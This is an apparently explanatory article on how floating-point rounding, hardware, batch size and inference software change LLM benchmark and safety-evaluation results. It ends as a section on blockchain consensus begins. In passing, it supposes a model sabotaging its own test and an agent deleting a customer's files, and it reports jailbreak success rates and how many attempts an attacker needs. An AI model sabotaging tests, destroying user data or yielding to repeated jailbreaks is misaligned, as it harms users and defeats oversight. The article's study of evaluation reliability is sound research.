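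Two of Fu and colleagues' findings seem to conflict with other work, but differences between the experiments may explain why. They found that the other questions in a batch could affect a model's output, whereas Cankaya found that the content of the other requests made no difference as long as their number stayed the same. The other questions in Fu and colleagues' tests varied in length, which probably changed the shapes of the matrices. Fu and colleagues also saw more variation in larger batches, whereas Yuan and colleagues saw slightly less. However, Fu and colleagues changed the other questions at each batch size, while Yuan and colleagues changed the type and number of GPUs.

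### Twelve configurations, one set of weights

To test how rounding differences affect benchmark scores, Yuan and colleagues ran four open models on five benchmarks: AIME'24 (30 questions from an American maths competition), MATH500 (500 maths problems), and the easy, medium and hard parts of LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Two were reasoning models, which could write up to 32,768 tokens per answer, and two were ordinary chat models, which could write up to 2,048.

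They ran every test with greedy decoding in twelve configurations, combining two GPU types (L40S and A100), two GPU counts (2 and 4) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). They then repeated all twelve in FP16 and FP32. The table gives the standard deviation of each model's accuracy over the twelve configurations, in percentage points.

| Model | BF16, AIME'24 | BF16, MATH500 | FP16, AIME'24 | FP16, MATH500 | FP32, AIME'24 | FP32, MATH500 |
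|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 1.04 | 5.74 | 1.12 | 0 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 1.59 | 6.00 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0.94 | 1.30 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.13 |

This work is known for a 9% variation, which is the 9.15 in the first row. That figure is a standard deviation, so the gap between the best and worst configurations was larger. In the six A100 configurations alone, the first model answered between 11 and 16 of the 30 AIME questions correctly in BF16, but always 13 in FP32. On the three LiveCodeBench tests, the standard deviations ranged from 0.4 to 2.3 points in BF16 and were below 0.8 in FP32.

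FP32 was the most stable format throughout, but FP16 was not always more stable than BF16. For one of the reasoning models, FP16 was less stable on AIME'24.

The text of the answers changed far more than the scores. In their main text, Yuan and colleagues report that over 90% of the first model's MATH500 answers diverged between configurations in BF16, against 2.2% in FP32. Their appendix gives higher figures, 99.6% and 5.8%. Even so, the standard deviation of the BF16 score was only about one point. The first divergence came after about 65 tokens on average in BF16 and after about 1,800 in FP32.

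For the same model in BF16, the number of tokens in an AIME answer also varied across configurations, with an average standard deviation of about 9,200. This variation is a problem for research on shortening chains of thought, where length is one of the results.

### The effect of GPU type alone

The twelve configurations vary in GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, so the 9.15-point spread does not isolate the effect of GPU type. Yuan and colleagues also report the spread within each GPU type, where only the other two factors vary. For the same model on AIME'24 in BF16, it was 5.44 points on the A100 and 11.81 on the L40S. If GPU type were the main cause, both figures would be well below 9.15.

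These three numbers imply that the average scores on the two GPU types differed by about 5 points, or one and a half questions. GPU type therefore accounts for about 8% of the total variation, measured in squared deviations. Splitting the twelve results at random into two equal groups would account for about 9% on average. On MATH500, the same calculation gives a difference of about 0.3 points. These data therefore show no sign that either GPU type gives better scores.

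GPU type clearly affects the text. Cooper and colleagues used a single GPU and a batch size of 32 in every run, so the differences they found between GPUs, on 31% to 100% of questions, reflect GPU type rather than GPU count or batch size. When they repeated runs on the same GPU, so that only the grouping of requests into batches varied, 0% to 25% of the pairs of answers differed. The two ranges are not strictly comparable, because the higher one counts a question if any two of three GPUs disagreed on it, but changing the GPU still clearly altered the text more often than regrouping the requests did.

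The score depends little on which factor caused the first token to change. Once two outputs diverge, the rest of the text depends on the model and the question, not on the size of the rounding error that separated them.

### A new configuration as a new random draw

A standard deviation of 9.15 points sounds alarming, but AIME'24 has only 30 questions, so each one is worth 3.3 points. If a model answers n questions and has the same chance p of getting each one right, the standard deviation of its score is

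√(p(1 − p)/n)

For 30 questions that are each a coin flip, this gives a standard deviation of 9.1 points. Fresh random sampling on a single machine could thus produce about the same spread. The close match is partly luck, because a standard deviation estimated from twelve results is uncertain by about a fifth. The 9.1 figure is also an upper bound, because a real model solves some questions almost every time and others almost never, which makes the spread smaller.

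Yuan and colleagues also ran this model on AIME'24 with random sampling at temperature 0.7, averaging 16 or 64 runs in each configuration. Scaling the spread of those averages up to a single run gives a better estimate of sampling variation, between 3 and 7 points depending on the number format and the number of runs. The spread under greedy decoding was 5.44 points on the A100 and higher on the L40S, so changing the configuration moved the score about as much as a new random sample would have, or perhaps somewhat more.

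The MATH500 figures are much smaller for the same reason. With 500 questions and an accuracy of about 87%, the formula gives at most 1.5 points, and the measured value was 1.04. Rounding disturbed the model at least as much on MATH500, where almost every answer diverged, but the changes averaged out over more questions.

The zeros for AIME'24 in FP32 show only that the scores were reproducible. The first model scored 43.3% in all six A100 configurations in FP32, but it averaged about 54% over 64 sampled runs. Part of that gap may come from greedy decoding, which can work poorly for reasoning models. But the 43.3% still comes from a single attempt at each question, and repeating that attempt exactly on other hardware adds no information about how good the model is.

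Yuan and colleagues argue that rounding also harms reproducibility when researchers average many sampled runs. Their evidence is the spread of these averages over six A100 configurations:

| AIME'24, random sampling | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 | Coin-flip bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 runs | 0.60 to 1.72 | 0.23 to 1.88 | 0 to 1.18 | 2.3 |
| Average of 64 runs | 0.18 to 0.88 | 0.14 to 0.85 | 0 to 0.74 | 1.1 |

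The ranges cover the four models, and the last column is the 9.1 points from above divided by the square root of the number of runs. Every measured value is below this bound, so sampling noise could account for all of them, and these results do not isolate the effect of rounding.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored exactly 11.46% in all six FP32 configurations with 16 runs, which suggests that the configurations used the same random seeds. In BF16, its scores ranged from 9.4% to 11.3%, apparently because rounding replaced one set of random samples with another. Either set would be equally useful for estimating the model's average score.

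Yuan and colleagues advise that BF16 may need substantially more runs than FP32 for the same statistical confidence, but this goes further than their data. If rounding only swaps one random draw for another, it adds nothing to the uncertainty that sampling already causes. For the first model, the 64-run averages varied more in FP32 (0.74 points) than in BF16 (0.37). Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the small number of questions, which is reasonable, but the same explanation applies to the cases where BF16 varied more. Their main advice, to run many samples and report error bars, holds up well.

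### Scatter or a shift in the mean?

Random scatter in benchmark scores is fairly harmless because it averages out over more questions or runs. A consistent shift would be worse because repetition would not remove it, for example if one chip or number format made a model score two points lower every time.

Studies so far mostly find that rounding differences change individual answers in both directions, rather than consistently raising or lowering scores. When Du and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 100 maths questions in BF16 and FP16, nine answers were right only in BF16 and ten only in FP16. Although 19 answers changed, the total score differed by only one point, at 27% in BF16 and 28% in FP16. Fewer answers changed in a higher-scoring setup with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which scored 66% and had only 2% of its answers change between right and wrong.

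Outputs with different text often produce the same test result, especially in programming. On HumanEval, which tests models on writing short programs, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct produced identical text in the two formats for only 26.2% of the problems, but both programs passed or both failed the automatic tests for 97.6%.

In the sampled scores from Yuan and colleagues, averaged over all six configurations, neither BF16 nor FP32 scored consistently higher. With 64 runs per configuration, the first reasoning model scored 54.9% on AIME'24 in BF16, 54.5% in FP16 and 54.4% in FP32. The other reasoning model scored 1.2 points lower in BF16 than in FP32 on AIME'24, but about 1 point higher on MATH500. Sampling noise could explain differences of this size.

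Diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens at once instead of generating them from left to right, seem to behave similarly. *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism* (2026) reports that their overall accuracy is very stable across number formats, GPU types and batch sizes, although individual answers vary. Xu and Chen's comparison of two NVIDIA GPUs fits this pattern.

These results do not rule out a small shift in scores. NVIDIA's tensor cores truncate towards zero, so their errors are not symmetrical, and a coarse enough format will damage a model. Small shifts are also hard to detect. At an accuracy of 50%, reducing the standard error to a quarter of a percentage point takes about 40,000 graded answers, and most of these studies used far fewer. They do make it unlikely that rounding alone causes a consistent difference of several points in the usual 16-bit formats.

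### AlphaFold 3 on Google, NVIDIA and Intel chips

The largest comparison across chip makers concerns proteins instead of text. For each random seed, AlphaFold 3 generates five candidate structures, gives each a confidence score, and returns the highest-scoring one. Two candidates can have nearly equal scores, just as two tokens can.

For *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction*, Lorenzo Pazienza ran AlphaFold 3 with the same inputs, weights and seeds on two generations of Google TPUs (v5e and v6e), three NVIDIA GPUs (L4, A100 and H100) and an Intel Xeon processor. The main test used 60 proteins, each bound to a small molecule, and five seeds per protein, for a total of 300 predictions. A prediction counts as a success if the small molecule lies within 2 ångströms (0.2 nanometres) of its measured position and the structure passes physical checks.

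AlphaFold 3 compiles its program before running, and on GPUs this can involve autotuning. Pazienza separately measured the effect of recompiling to avoid attributing differences caused by autotuning to the hardware.

| What changed | Different top prediction | Changed between success and failure |
|---|---|---|
| Recompiled on either TPU | 0% | 0% |
| Recompiled on the L4 | 7.3% | 1.7% |
| TPU v5e to TPU v6e | 18.0% | 3.7% |
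| TPU v6e to NVIDIA L4 | 20.7% | 3.3% |
| New random seed on the TPU v6e | not comparable | 9.7% |

The top prediction also changed in 20.7% of cases between the A100 and the H100, and in 19.2% between the L4 and the Intel processor. Switching to another manufacturer's chip did not change predictions much more often than switching chip generations. For every pair except the L4 and the A100, the difference was clearly larger than recompilation alone would explain.

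Near-ties again seem to be the reason. The median gap between the two best confidence scores was 0.0012, and changing the platform moved the scores by a quarter to half that much. The two TPUs disagreed on the top structure 38% of the time in the fifth of predictions with the smallest gaps, and 7% of the time in the fifth with the largest. Pazienza specified this analysis after seeing the main results, so it is weaker evidence than the preregistered rates. But in a later experiment, adding small random errors inside the model on one TPU changed the top prediction at similar rates.

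When the top prediction changed, the small molecule's position in the two structures typically differed by less than 0.2 ångströms, far less than the 2 ångströms the success criterion allows. Most changes between success and failure occurred because one structure narrowly failed a physical check on the distance between the molecule and the protein.

Even so, rounding differences can change a benchmark score. With five seeds per protein, the success rate of the final output differed by as much as 6.7 points between platforms, or 4 of the 60 proteins. But this was the largest difference in six comparisons, and recompiling on the L4, with no change of platform, changed its success rate by 5 points. When Pazienza ran up to 20 seeds, the TPU v5e and the L4 stayed within 1.7 points of each other. The success rate per seed was between 70% and 71% on all five accelerators. The platform again changed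 individual results, but no chip was consistently better.

The v5e and the L4 returned different structures more often with more seeds, 26% of the time with one seed and 48% with twenty. Twenty seeds produce a hundred candidates, which presumably leaves a smaller gap between the best two.

### Differences that look like rounding

People who know about floating-point arithmetic may blame it too quickly when two machines give different answers. For example, the date in Llama 3.2's prompt template produced apparent differences of up to 37.6% between GPUs. It also produced differences between repeated runs on one GPU if the runs fell on different days, so it could be mistaken for either a hardware effect or ordinary nondeterminism. The other two models that Cooper and colleagues tested have no date in their templates. The Llama prompts that Yuan and colleagues print have a fixed date, 26 July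 2024, so this problem should not affect their results.

Changing the date in a prompt can affect scores as well as text. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models on six datasets, changing only the date in the system prompt, the instructions that the software places before the user's question. They tried every date in 2024 and checked that no multiple-choice question had an answer that depends on the date. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, scores on the best and worst dates differed by 7.75 points on average and by 14.4 points for the most sensitive model. On multiple-choice tests, the average difference was 2.5 points.

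No date was consistently better. A date that raised one model's score above its yearly average did the same for another model only 51% of the time, which is what chance would give. Changing the date therefore also acts like a new random draw. Reporting the gap between the best and worst dates makes the effect look rather dramatic, because the highest and lowest of several hundred random draws are typically about six standard deviations apart.

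Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also made a fairer comparison with other sources of variation, using Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy as a percentage of average accuracy.

| What varied | Variation in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Date (all of 2024) | 0.78% |
| Wording of the system prompt (6 versions) | 0.78% |
| Order of the answer options (5 random orders) | 0.75% |
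| Batch size (1 to 128) | 0.61% |
| Number format (BF16, FP16, FP32) | 0.52% |
| GPU (A100, A40, RTX 4090) | 0.48% |

The date had a larger effect than the hardware, but less than twice as large. Three GPUs are too few for a precise figure. The software scored each MMLU question from the probabilities of a single answer token, so a changed token early in the output could not lead to a different chain of reasoning.

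Results can also vary between online services that host the same open model, because each company uses its own hardware, software and settings. *Token Arena* (2026) compares 19 services that offer gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Their overall quality scores differed by up to 4.8 points, and their AIME 2025 scores by up to 9.5 points. The AIME difference is weak evidence by itself. The test has only 30 questions, so 19 identical services could easily differ by that much through chance unless each score averages many runs.

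One cause of differences in outputs and scores is quantization, which means storing the model's weights with fewer bits to save memory and time. Quantization changes the weights themselves as well as the rounding, so the result is strictly speaking a different model, and it may be consistently worse. Users often can't tell whether they are getting a quantized model. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where people compare the answers of different models, warns that some providers may serve versions with 8 bits or fewer without saying so. Prompts also affected results on the site, where one model, Chocolatine, needed its own system prompt to perform comparably with the others.

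Even a careful test may not identify why outputs differ. *DiFR* compared the output of five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B with that of a trusted reference copy, using 2,000 prompts at temperature 0. The services varied substantially in how closely they matched the reference. Groq's output was close enough to support its description of its service as nearly BF16. But a poor match could result from either heavy quantization or a harmless difference in the chat template or the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.

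The direction of a score difference can help narrow down its cause. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compares models reached through a programming interface (API) with the same models in their public chatbots. On two benchmarks, the scores differed by 2.4 points on average, and in most of the study's comparisons the API did at least as well as the chatbot. Changing the sampling settings or the reasoning budget was as likely to raise accuracy as to lower it. Rounding differences have so far also shown no preferred direction. If one service keeps scoring lower than another on thousands of questions, the prompt, the quantization and the surrounding software are therefore more likely causes than the order in which a chip adds numbers.

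## What this means for published safety evaluations

A safety evaluation usually reports a rate, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. Some evaluations also describe single outputs, such as an answer in which the model explained how to make a weapon. On different hardware, the rate may barely change even if many of the answers do, but a specific answer may not reappear the first time the evaluation is rerun.

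### Refusals at temperature 0

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table shows the share of requests for which the five labels were not all the same.

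| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% |

The seed has no effect at temperature 0, so the five runs were repeats. They all used A100 GPUs, so the figures do not measure differences between chip types. Larsen attributes the variation at temperature 0 to GPU arithmetic and to the judge, which ran at temperature 1.

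To estimate how many label changes the judge caused, Larsen looked at requests for which all five answers were byte-identical, so any change of label had to come from the judge. The label changed for 1 of 643 such requests with Llama and 9 of 154 with Qwen 2.5. Nine is a minimum for Qwen 2.5, because the judge can be just as inconsistent about answers that differ. If it was equally inconsistent across all 876 requests, it would account for about 51 of Qwen 2.5's 81 label changes, but only one or two of Llama's roughly 45. The Llama figure is therefore the better guide to the effect of rounding.

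Automatic labels can be misleading, because they can change when a response's wording changes but the model's behaviour does not. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, ran safety prompts through three small models at different batch sizes, and automatic scoring found a changed label in 0.51% of cases. Kadadekar then read 63 of the cases with changed labels and judged only 17 to be real changes in behaviour, which lowers the rate to about 0.16%. Many of the rest were refusals in different words. These rates are not comparable with Larsen's, because Larsen counts any disagreement among five runs and uses three labels.

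Kadadekar also tested the cause. On an H100, 55 of the suspect prompts produced 22 label changes with ordinary vLLM. With its batch-invariant mode, neither the labels nor the text changed. For these models, the label changes therefore came from how the kernels handle different batches.

### The effect on a refusal rate

Llama's 5.1% of 876 requests is about 45 requests. Suppose that each of them is a coin flip between refusal and compliance, and that the other 831 never change. If k requests out of n are coin flips, the difference between the refusal rates of two runs has a standard deviation of

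√(k/2) / n

For k = 45 and n = 876, this is 0.54 percentage points.

The coin-flip assumption is slightly pessimistic. At temperature 0, Llama's most common label for each request accounted for an average of 98.5% of the five runs, which implies about 71% for the unstable requests. The equivalent figure for five fair coin tosses that don't all agree is 67%. Some of the changes were also between partial and full compliance, which doesn't affect the refusal rate.

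The choice of these 876 requests adds more uncertainty to the refusal rate than random rounding effects do. At a refusal rate of 79%, about Llama's average in the study, the standard error is √(0.79 × 0.21/876), or 1.4 points. This already includes the random rounding effects, because the formula covers every reason an answer might or might not be a refusal, so a published rate with a proper error bar needs no further allowance for them.

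The smaller figure is still useful for comparing two laboratories that test the same weights on the same requests. In 95% of such comparisons, their refusal rates should differ by less than about 1.1 percentage points. If the rates differ by three points, rounding is an unlikely explanation, and the laboratories should compare their prompt templates and software.

Two runs will disagree on about half of the 45 unstable requests, so their lists of refused requests would differ by 22 or 23 entries, while the refusal rate would change by half a point.

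For Qwen 3 8B, the difference between runs is closer to the standard error. With 12% of requests unstable, the same calculation gives a difference of 0.8 points, compared with a standard error of 0.9 points at the model's refusal rate of 92.5%. Some of the instability probably comes from the judge.

### If the flips lean one way

All this assumes that an unstable request is equally likely to end in a refusal on both machines. The table shows what happens if one machine's rounding makes compliance more likely. It holds the share of unstable requests at 5.1%, varies their chance of a refusal, and gives the differences in percentage points.

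| Chance of refusal on an unstable request | Expected difference in rate | Random variation, 876 requests | Random variation, 8,760 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on both machines | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 75% on one, 50% on the other | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 100% on one, 0% on the other | 5.1 | 0 | 0 |

The last row would be a serious error, nearly four times the sampling error of the original evaluation.

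Kadadekar's batching tests show lopsided flips, but in opposite directions. Across 15 models, 159 flips went from compliance to refusal and 81 went the other way. In a separate test, which varied the other requests in the batch, 28 of 31 flips were towards the unsafe answer. Random flips should go both ways equally often, so these counts suggest a real bias. But they may also be lopsided because several test conditions share one baseline run, in which case a single unusual baseline answer could count as several flips in the same direction. The flips were also rare. The 15-model study had a net 78 flips towards refusal in 127,224 records, and the other test found no overall effect, although it could have missed one smaller than 4.7 points.

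Hardware can shift a model's decisions in one direction. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, ran a small neural network that predicts from census data whether a person has a job. By default, a common software library for Apple's M5 chip truncates the inputs of matrix multiplications to 10 fraction bits instead of rounding them. This changed only 31 of the network's 75,763 decisions (0.04%), but all in the same direction, and 27 of the 31 concerned men.

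### Tests on different chips

No published study appears to have run a set of refusal prompts through the same model and software on different chips and compared the labels, though a few have run similar comparisons.

Zhang and Chu also used Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to make 204,204 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a hospital patient would return within 30 days. In FP32, the decisions on two NVIDIA GPUs and one AMD GPU all matched those of a 64-bit reference run. In BF16, 586 decisions differed from the reference on an NVIDIA H100 and 554 on an AMD MI350X (just under 0.3% each). Only 31% of the decisions that changed on either chip changed on both. Refusals are harder to keep stable than these decisions, because a different token early in a long answer can change what follows, whereas the software read each decision directly from the logits of two tokens.

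In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) used a test with longer answers to measure how often open models invent facts when the documents they are given don't contain the answer. At temperature 0, the fabrication rates of seven models differed by 0.3 to 2.6 points between NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI300X. For one of these models, the rate differed by 2.4 points even between two H200 servers. Roig concludes that hardware does not meaningfully affect the results.

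That is probably right, but the comparison lists only the size of each difference, not its direction, and six of the seven models fabricated less on the AMD chip. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in eight, so this is weak evidence of a consistent difference between the chips.

DeepSeek V3.1 was a clear exception in Roig's results, fabricating 14.4% of the time on the AMD servers and 6.4% on the NVIDIA ones. Roig suspects that software caused the difference, because the two groups of servers ran vLLM versions from about two months apart.

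The number format seems to matter little for refusals, at least in small models. Kadadekar (2026), in *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, switched three model set-ups from FP16 to BF16, and only 36% to 53% of the outputs stayed identical. The AdvBench refusal rate changed by at most one point, and no safety score changed by more than 2.7 points. But individual comparisons could not reliably detect differences smaller than seven or eight points, so they rule out large effects but not small ones.

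The largest effects come from the inference engine, the program that runs the model. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran the same weights in six engines on one type of GPU. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals) varied by 8.9 points. They isolated the cause only on maths questions, not on the jailbreak prompts, and found that much of the difference on the maths questions came from hidden settings. One engine, Ollama, added an extra token at the start of the prompt and penalised the model for repeating words.

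Pape and colleagues varied the hardware only on the maths test. When they moved that DeepSeek model from an H100 to an L40, each engine's score changed by less than 0.7 points, while the engines differed from one another by about 17 points. Xu and Chen also found little evidence of a difference in accuracy between two GPUs. Of their 54 confidence intervals for that difference, two excluded zero, which is about what chance would produce.

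### Single answers, rare behaviour and agent tasks

A saved transcript is good evidence that a model produced an output once, but poor evidence that it generally complies with the prompt. In Larsen's example, Llama responded to a request for copyrighted text with two refusals, eleven partial answers and seven full ones, so two evaluators who each ran the prompt once could honestly report opposite results.

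How much this matters depends on the subject of the request. At least 16 of the 20 answers had the same label for all 15 requests about self-harm, but for only 11% of the 112 requests about copyright. Larsen suggests that answers vary more when it is unclear whether a request is harmful. Most of the variation comes from sampling, since these counts include answers at higher temperatures, but rounding can also change the answers to such borderline requests.

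Rare behaviours are hard to reproduce even on the same machine. Suppose an evaluator sees a model sabotage its own test once in 5,000 sampled runs. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 900. Even if it is exactly 1 in 5,000, another 5,000 runs with new seeds will contain no sabotage 37% of the time. Reusing the old seeds on a different chip helps little, because rounding differences can make the runs effectively new random draws. At that rate, an outside group would need about 15,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour again. Finding nothing in fewer runs would not refute the original report.

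Long agent tasks, in which a model takes many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line, are the least repeatable. An agent that writes 20,000 tokens in BF16 is almost certain to diverge, and a different command then changes the files and web pages it sees next.

The success rate over many tasks and attempts can still be stable, but agent tests are often small. With one attempt at each of 20 tasks, the standard error can be as large as 11 percentage points. To learn how typical one striking action was, an evaluator can save the state of the environment just before the action and run the agent from there many times. This shows how often the agent takes that action in that situation, and other laboratories can check the rate without reproducing the original run bit for bit.

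### Scores near a pass mark

A small change in a score can reverse a decision that depends on a threshold. Zhang and Chu studied this with fairness audits, where a model passes if its selection rates for two groups differ by no more than 0.05. They used this limit for diagnosis and don't present it as a legal standard.

Switching only the language model's arithmetic to TF32 on an H100 changed 41 of its 204,204 decisions and no verdict in the tests planned in advance. But when the records were weighted to represent the whole population, one gap rose from 0.04999 to 0.0501 on one GPU and 0.0503 on another, so the model went from passing to failing.

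Lower-precision formats had larger effects. Mistral Small 3.2, a model with 24 billion parameters, selected 45% of people in FP32 and 54% when vLLM ran it in FP8. The gap between men and women fell from 0.0567 to 0.0417, so the model failed in FP32 but passed in FP8. But FP8 had not made the model fairer. When Zhang and Chu had both versions select the same number of people, the FP8 gap was 0.0541, which fails.

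At the thresholds set in advance, every pass-or-fail verdict that changed was already uncertain before the hardware changed, because the confidence interval included the threshold.

The same applies to the refusal example. Suppose a model's expected refusal rate on the 876 requests is 79.3%, the pass mark is 79%, and 45 of the requests have an even chance of being refused on each run. A single run then falls below the mark about 22% of the time, and two laboratories reach opposite verdicts about a third of the time. An evaluator who reports "79.3%, standard error 1.4 points" has already told readers that the result is too close to the pass mark to call.

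Zhang and Chu recommend that auditors list the acceptable hardware and software configurations before scoring, run the model in each one, and report the range of results alongside the sampling error. The auditor should choose the list, because a company that chose its own could leave out the configurations in which its model fails.

### Should evaluators enforce determinism?

Thinking Machines treat differences between repeated runs as a bug that engineers should fix. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that eliminating these differences is the wrong goal for language models. A language model defines a probability distribution over possible answers, so a test that records one fixed answer per prompt misses the others. They argue that single deterministic runs underestimate risk in safety testing because dangerous answers may appear only after many samples. They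 would rather evaluators check that the distribution of answers and their meaning stay stable.

In Larsen's data, a single run of Llama matched the majority label of five runs for 98.7% of requests at temperature 0, but for only 90.3% at temperature 1. A single test at temperature 0 is therefore a reliable guide to behaviour at that temperature, but users often run models at higher temperatures, and an attacker can repeat a request. For 454 of the 3,504 combinations of request and model, the model fully complied at least once in 20 answers. In 69% of those 454 combinations, an attacker could expect to succeed within five attempts.

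However, sampling does not always make a model look worse on average. The overall rate of full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%, perhaps because the answers were less coherent. A single greedy run mainly misses how many different requests can sometimes succeed.

Evaluators don't need to keep the arithmetic unpredictable to measure the distribution of a model's outputs. On a fully deterministic system, they can draw 1,000 samples at temperature 1 and reproduce each one if they record the seeds. Joshi and colleagues distinguish deliberate sampling from variation caused by hardware, but their arguments against determinism mostly apply to testing with one greedy answer.

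Rounding noise is also a bad substitute for sampling. If the model gives one token a probability of 60% and another 40%, their logits differ by about 0.4. Switching GPUs typically changes that gap by 0.06 in BF16, so greedy decoding will almost always choose the first token on every GPU, while sampling at temperature 1 chooses the second 40% of the time. Repeating a greedy test on ten kinds of hardware would mostly reveal near-ties and provide little information about the other answers the model might give.

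Exact replay is useful for finding out why something happened. Kadadekar could attribute the 22 changed labels to batch-dependent kernels because all 22 changes disappeared in batch-invariant mode. Larsen could not fully separate the judge's inconsistency from the model's, and notes that doing so would require a deterministic judge and deterministic settings for the model.

The same applies to incident reviews. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's files and an investigator wants to know whether an ambiguous instruction was to blame. If the system is deterministic, the investigator can replay the incident, confirm that the agent deletes the files again, then change the instruction and see whether the outcome changes. Without exact replay, the outcome might change because of rounding, and the investigator would need to compare many runs of both versions. Joshi and colleagues accept this use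 and call bitwise determinism extremely valuable for debugging, regression testing and some scientific audits.

Replaying a run explains one event, but investigators have to sample repeatedly to measure how often such events occur. Repeated sampling therefore matters more than bitwise reproducibility for published safety rates, while both help with reports of single incidents.

### One model on three hardware platforms

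A company may serve one model on several kinds of chip, but a safety test usually runs on only some of them. Anthropic, for example, runs Claude on NVIDIA GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), three infrastructure faults intermittently lowered the quality of Claude's answers between August and early September 2025. The company's incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the problem as resolved on 17 September.

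One fault occurred on TPUs because parts of the calculation that should have agreed on the most probable token were running at different precisions, some in BF16 and some in FP32. Anthropic had already found in December 2024 that its TPU code sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature 0. This is much worse than an ordinary near-tie, where either token is a reasonable choice, because the software could discard a token that was far more probable than the others.

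InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the symptoms differed between platforms. In the worst hour, a routing error, separate from the precision fault, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. According to Anthropic, users' first complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback, and it began a full investigation only in late August, as the reports persisted.

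A safety result from one platform does not automatically hold on others. Correct implementations on different chips should give similar refusal rates if floating-point differences turn refusals into compliance about as often as the reverse. But each platform also has its own compiler, kernels and configuration, and a fault in any of them can shift results in one direction. The test date also matters, because an evaluation in July 2025 could not have detected a fault that engineers introduced in August.

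Checking each platform need not take a large test set. If the evaluator uses the same 876 requests on both platforms, random flips produce a difference of only about 0.5 points, so a real gap of two points would be detectable. With a fresh set of requests on each platform, the standard deviation of the difference would be 1.9 points, and the same gap would be indistinguishable from noise. Even with the same requests, the test can miss an intermittent fault, because a fault that spoils one answer in 200 changes the refusal rate by at most half a point.

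### What researchers disclose about their set-up

Readers can judge whether a result is likely to hold elsewhere only if they know how the evaluator produced it. Pape and colleagues propose a list of what to report when researchers run a model themselves:

- the inference engine and its version
- the exact model file and number format
- the hardware
- the decoding settings
- how the software builds the prompt
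- any optimisations that were switched on

They also ask for repeated runs and for scores on individual questions. For models accessed through a company's API, they ask for the provider, exact model name, date, all request settings and any identifier the service returns for its current configuration.

Much published research doesn't specify the software used to run its models. Pape and colleagues used a language model to examine 9,018 conference papers from 2023 to 2025 that involved running open models locally. Of the 2,257 papers without a link to code, only 36% named the inference engine. Among papers that linked directly to a GitHub repository, 63% of the repositories specified the software environment. The sample covered papers on all subjects, not only safety.

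Larsen's paper reports most of the items on the list. It gives the GPU, the versions of vLLM, PyTorch and CUDA, the batch size, the seeds and temperatures, and the judge's settings. It does not give the number format. This omission matters because Cankaya found that format and precision cause the largest numerical differences. In the batching study, Kadadekar gives all the main details for the test of batch-invariant kernels, including the number format, but describes the hardware for the whole set of studies only as local and rented GPUs.

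A version label can also be less precise than it looks. Roig's NVIDIA servers ran the vLLM release tagged "latest", which refers to different software from one month to the next. Roig recorded when it was downloaded, which made it possible to suspect that a software difference caused DeepSeek's odd result.

Zhang and Chu's stricter standard also requires kernel library versions and batching settings. They admit that their own records don't meet it.

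A short statement of what should and should not reproduce may help readers more than a long list of software versions. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) includes one. According to that statement, its accuracy measures should agree within their confidence intervals on a different GPU and lead to the same choice of model layers. The last digits may change, and the example texts may not match word for word. The judge's scores can shift slightly even on the same hardware.

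## Why floating-point differences break blockchain consensus

Machines on a blockchain check one another by repeating each calculation and comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints of the results. If the results differ by even one bit, the hashes don't match, whereas a refusal rate can stay the same when a few answers change. Developers who want to run AI models on networks of strangers' computers have tried three approaches to this problem: making every machine compute the same bits, accepting results that are close enough, and allowing only one type of chip.

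### Agreement by repeated execution

A blockchain is a record that many computers keep jointly, although their owners don't trust one another. Ethereum, one of the largest, also runs programs called smart contracts. Its documentation, *Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM)*, describes each update as a function:

Y(S, T) = S′

S is the old state of all accounts and programs, T is a set of new transactions, and S′ is the new state.

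To compare states quickly, the software hashes small pieces of the data, then hashes those hashes together until one root hash remains. Consensys explains that changing any piece of the data changes the root. According to the *Ethereum Whitepaper* (2014), a machine checks a new block by applying its transactions in order to the state after the previous block, then comparing the resulting root hash with the one in the new block. If they differ, the machine rejects the block.

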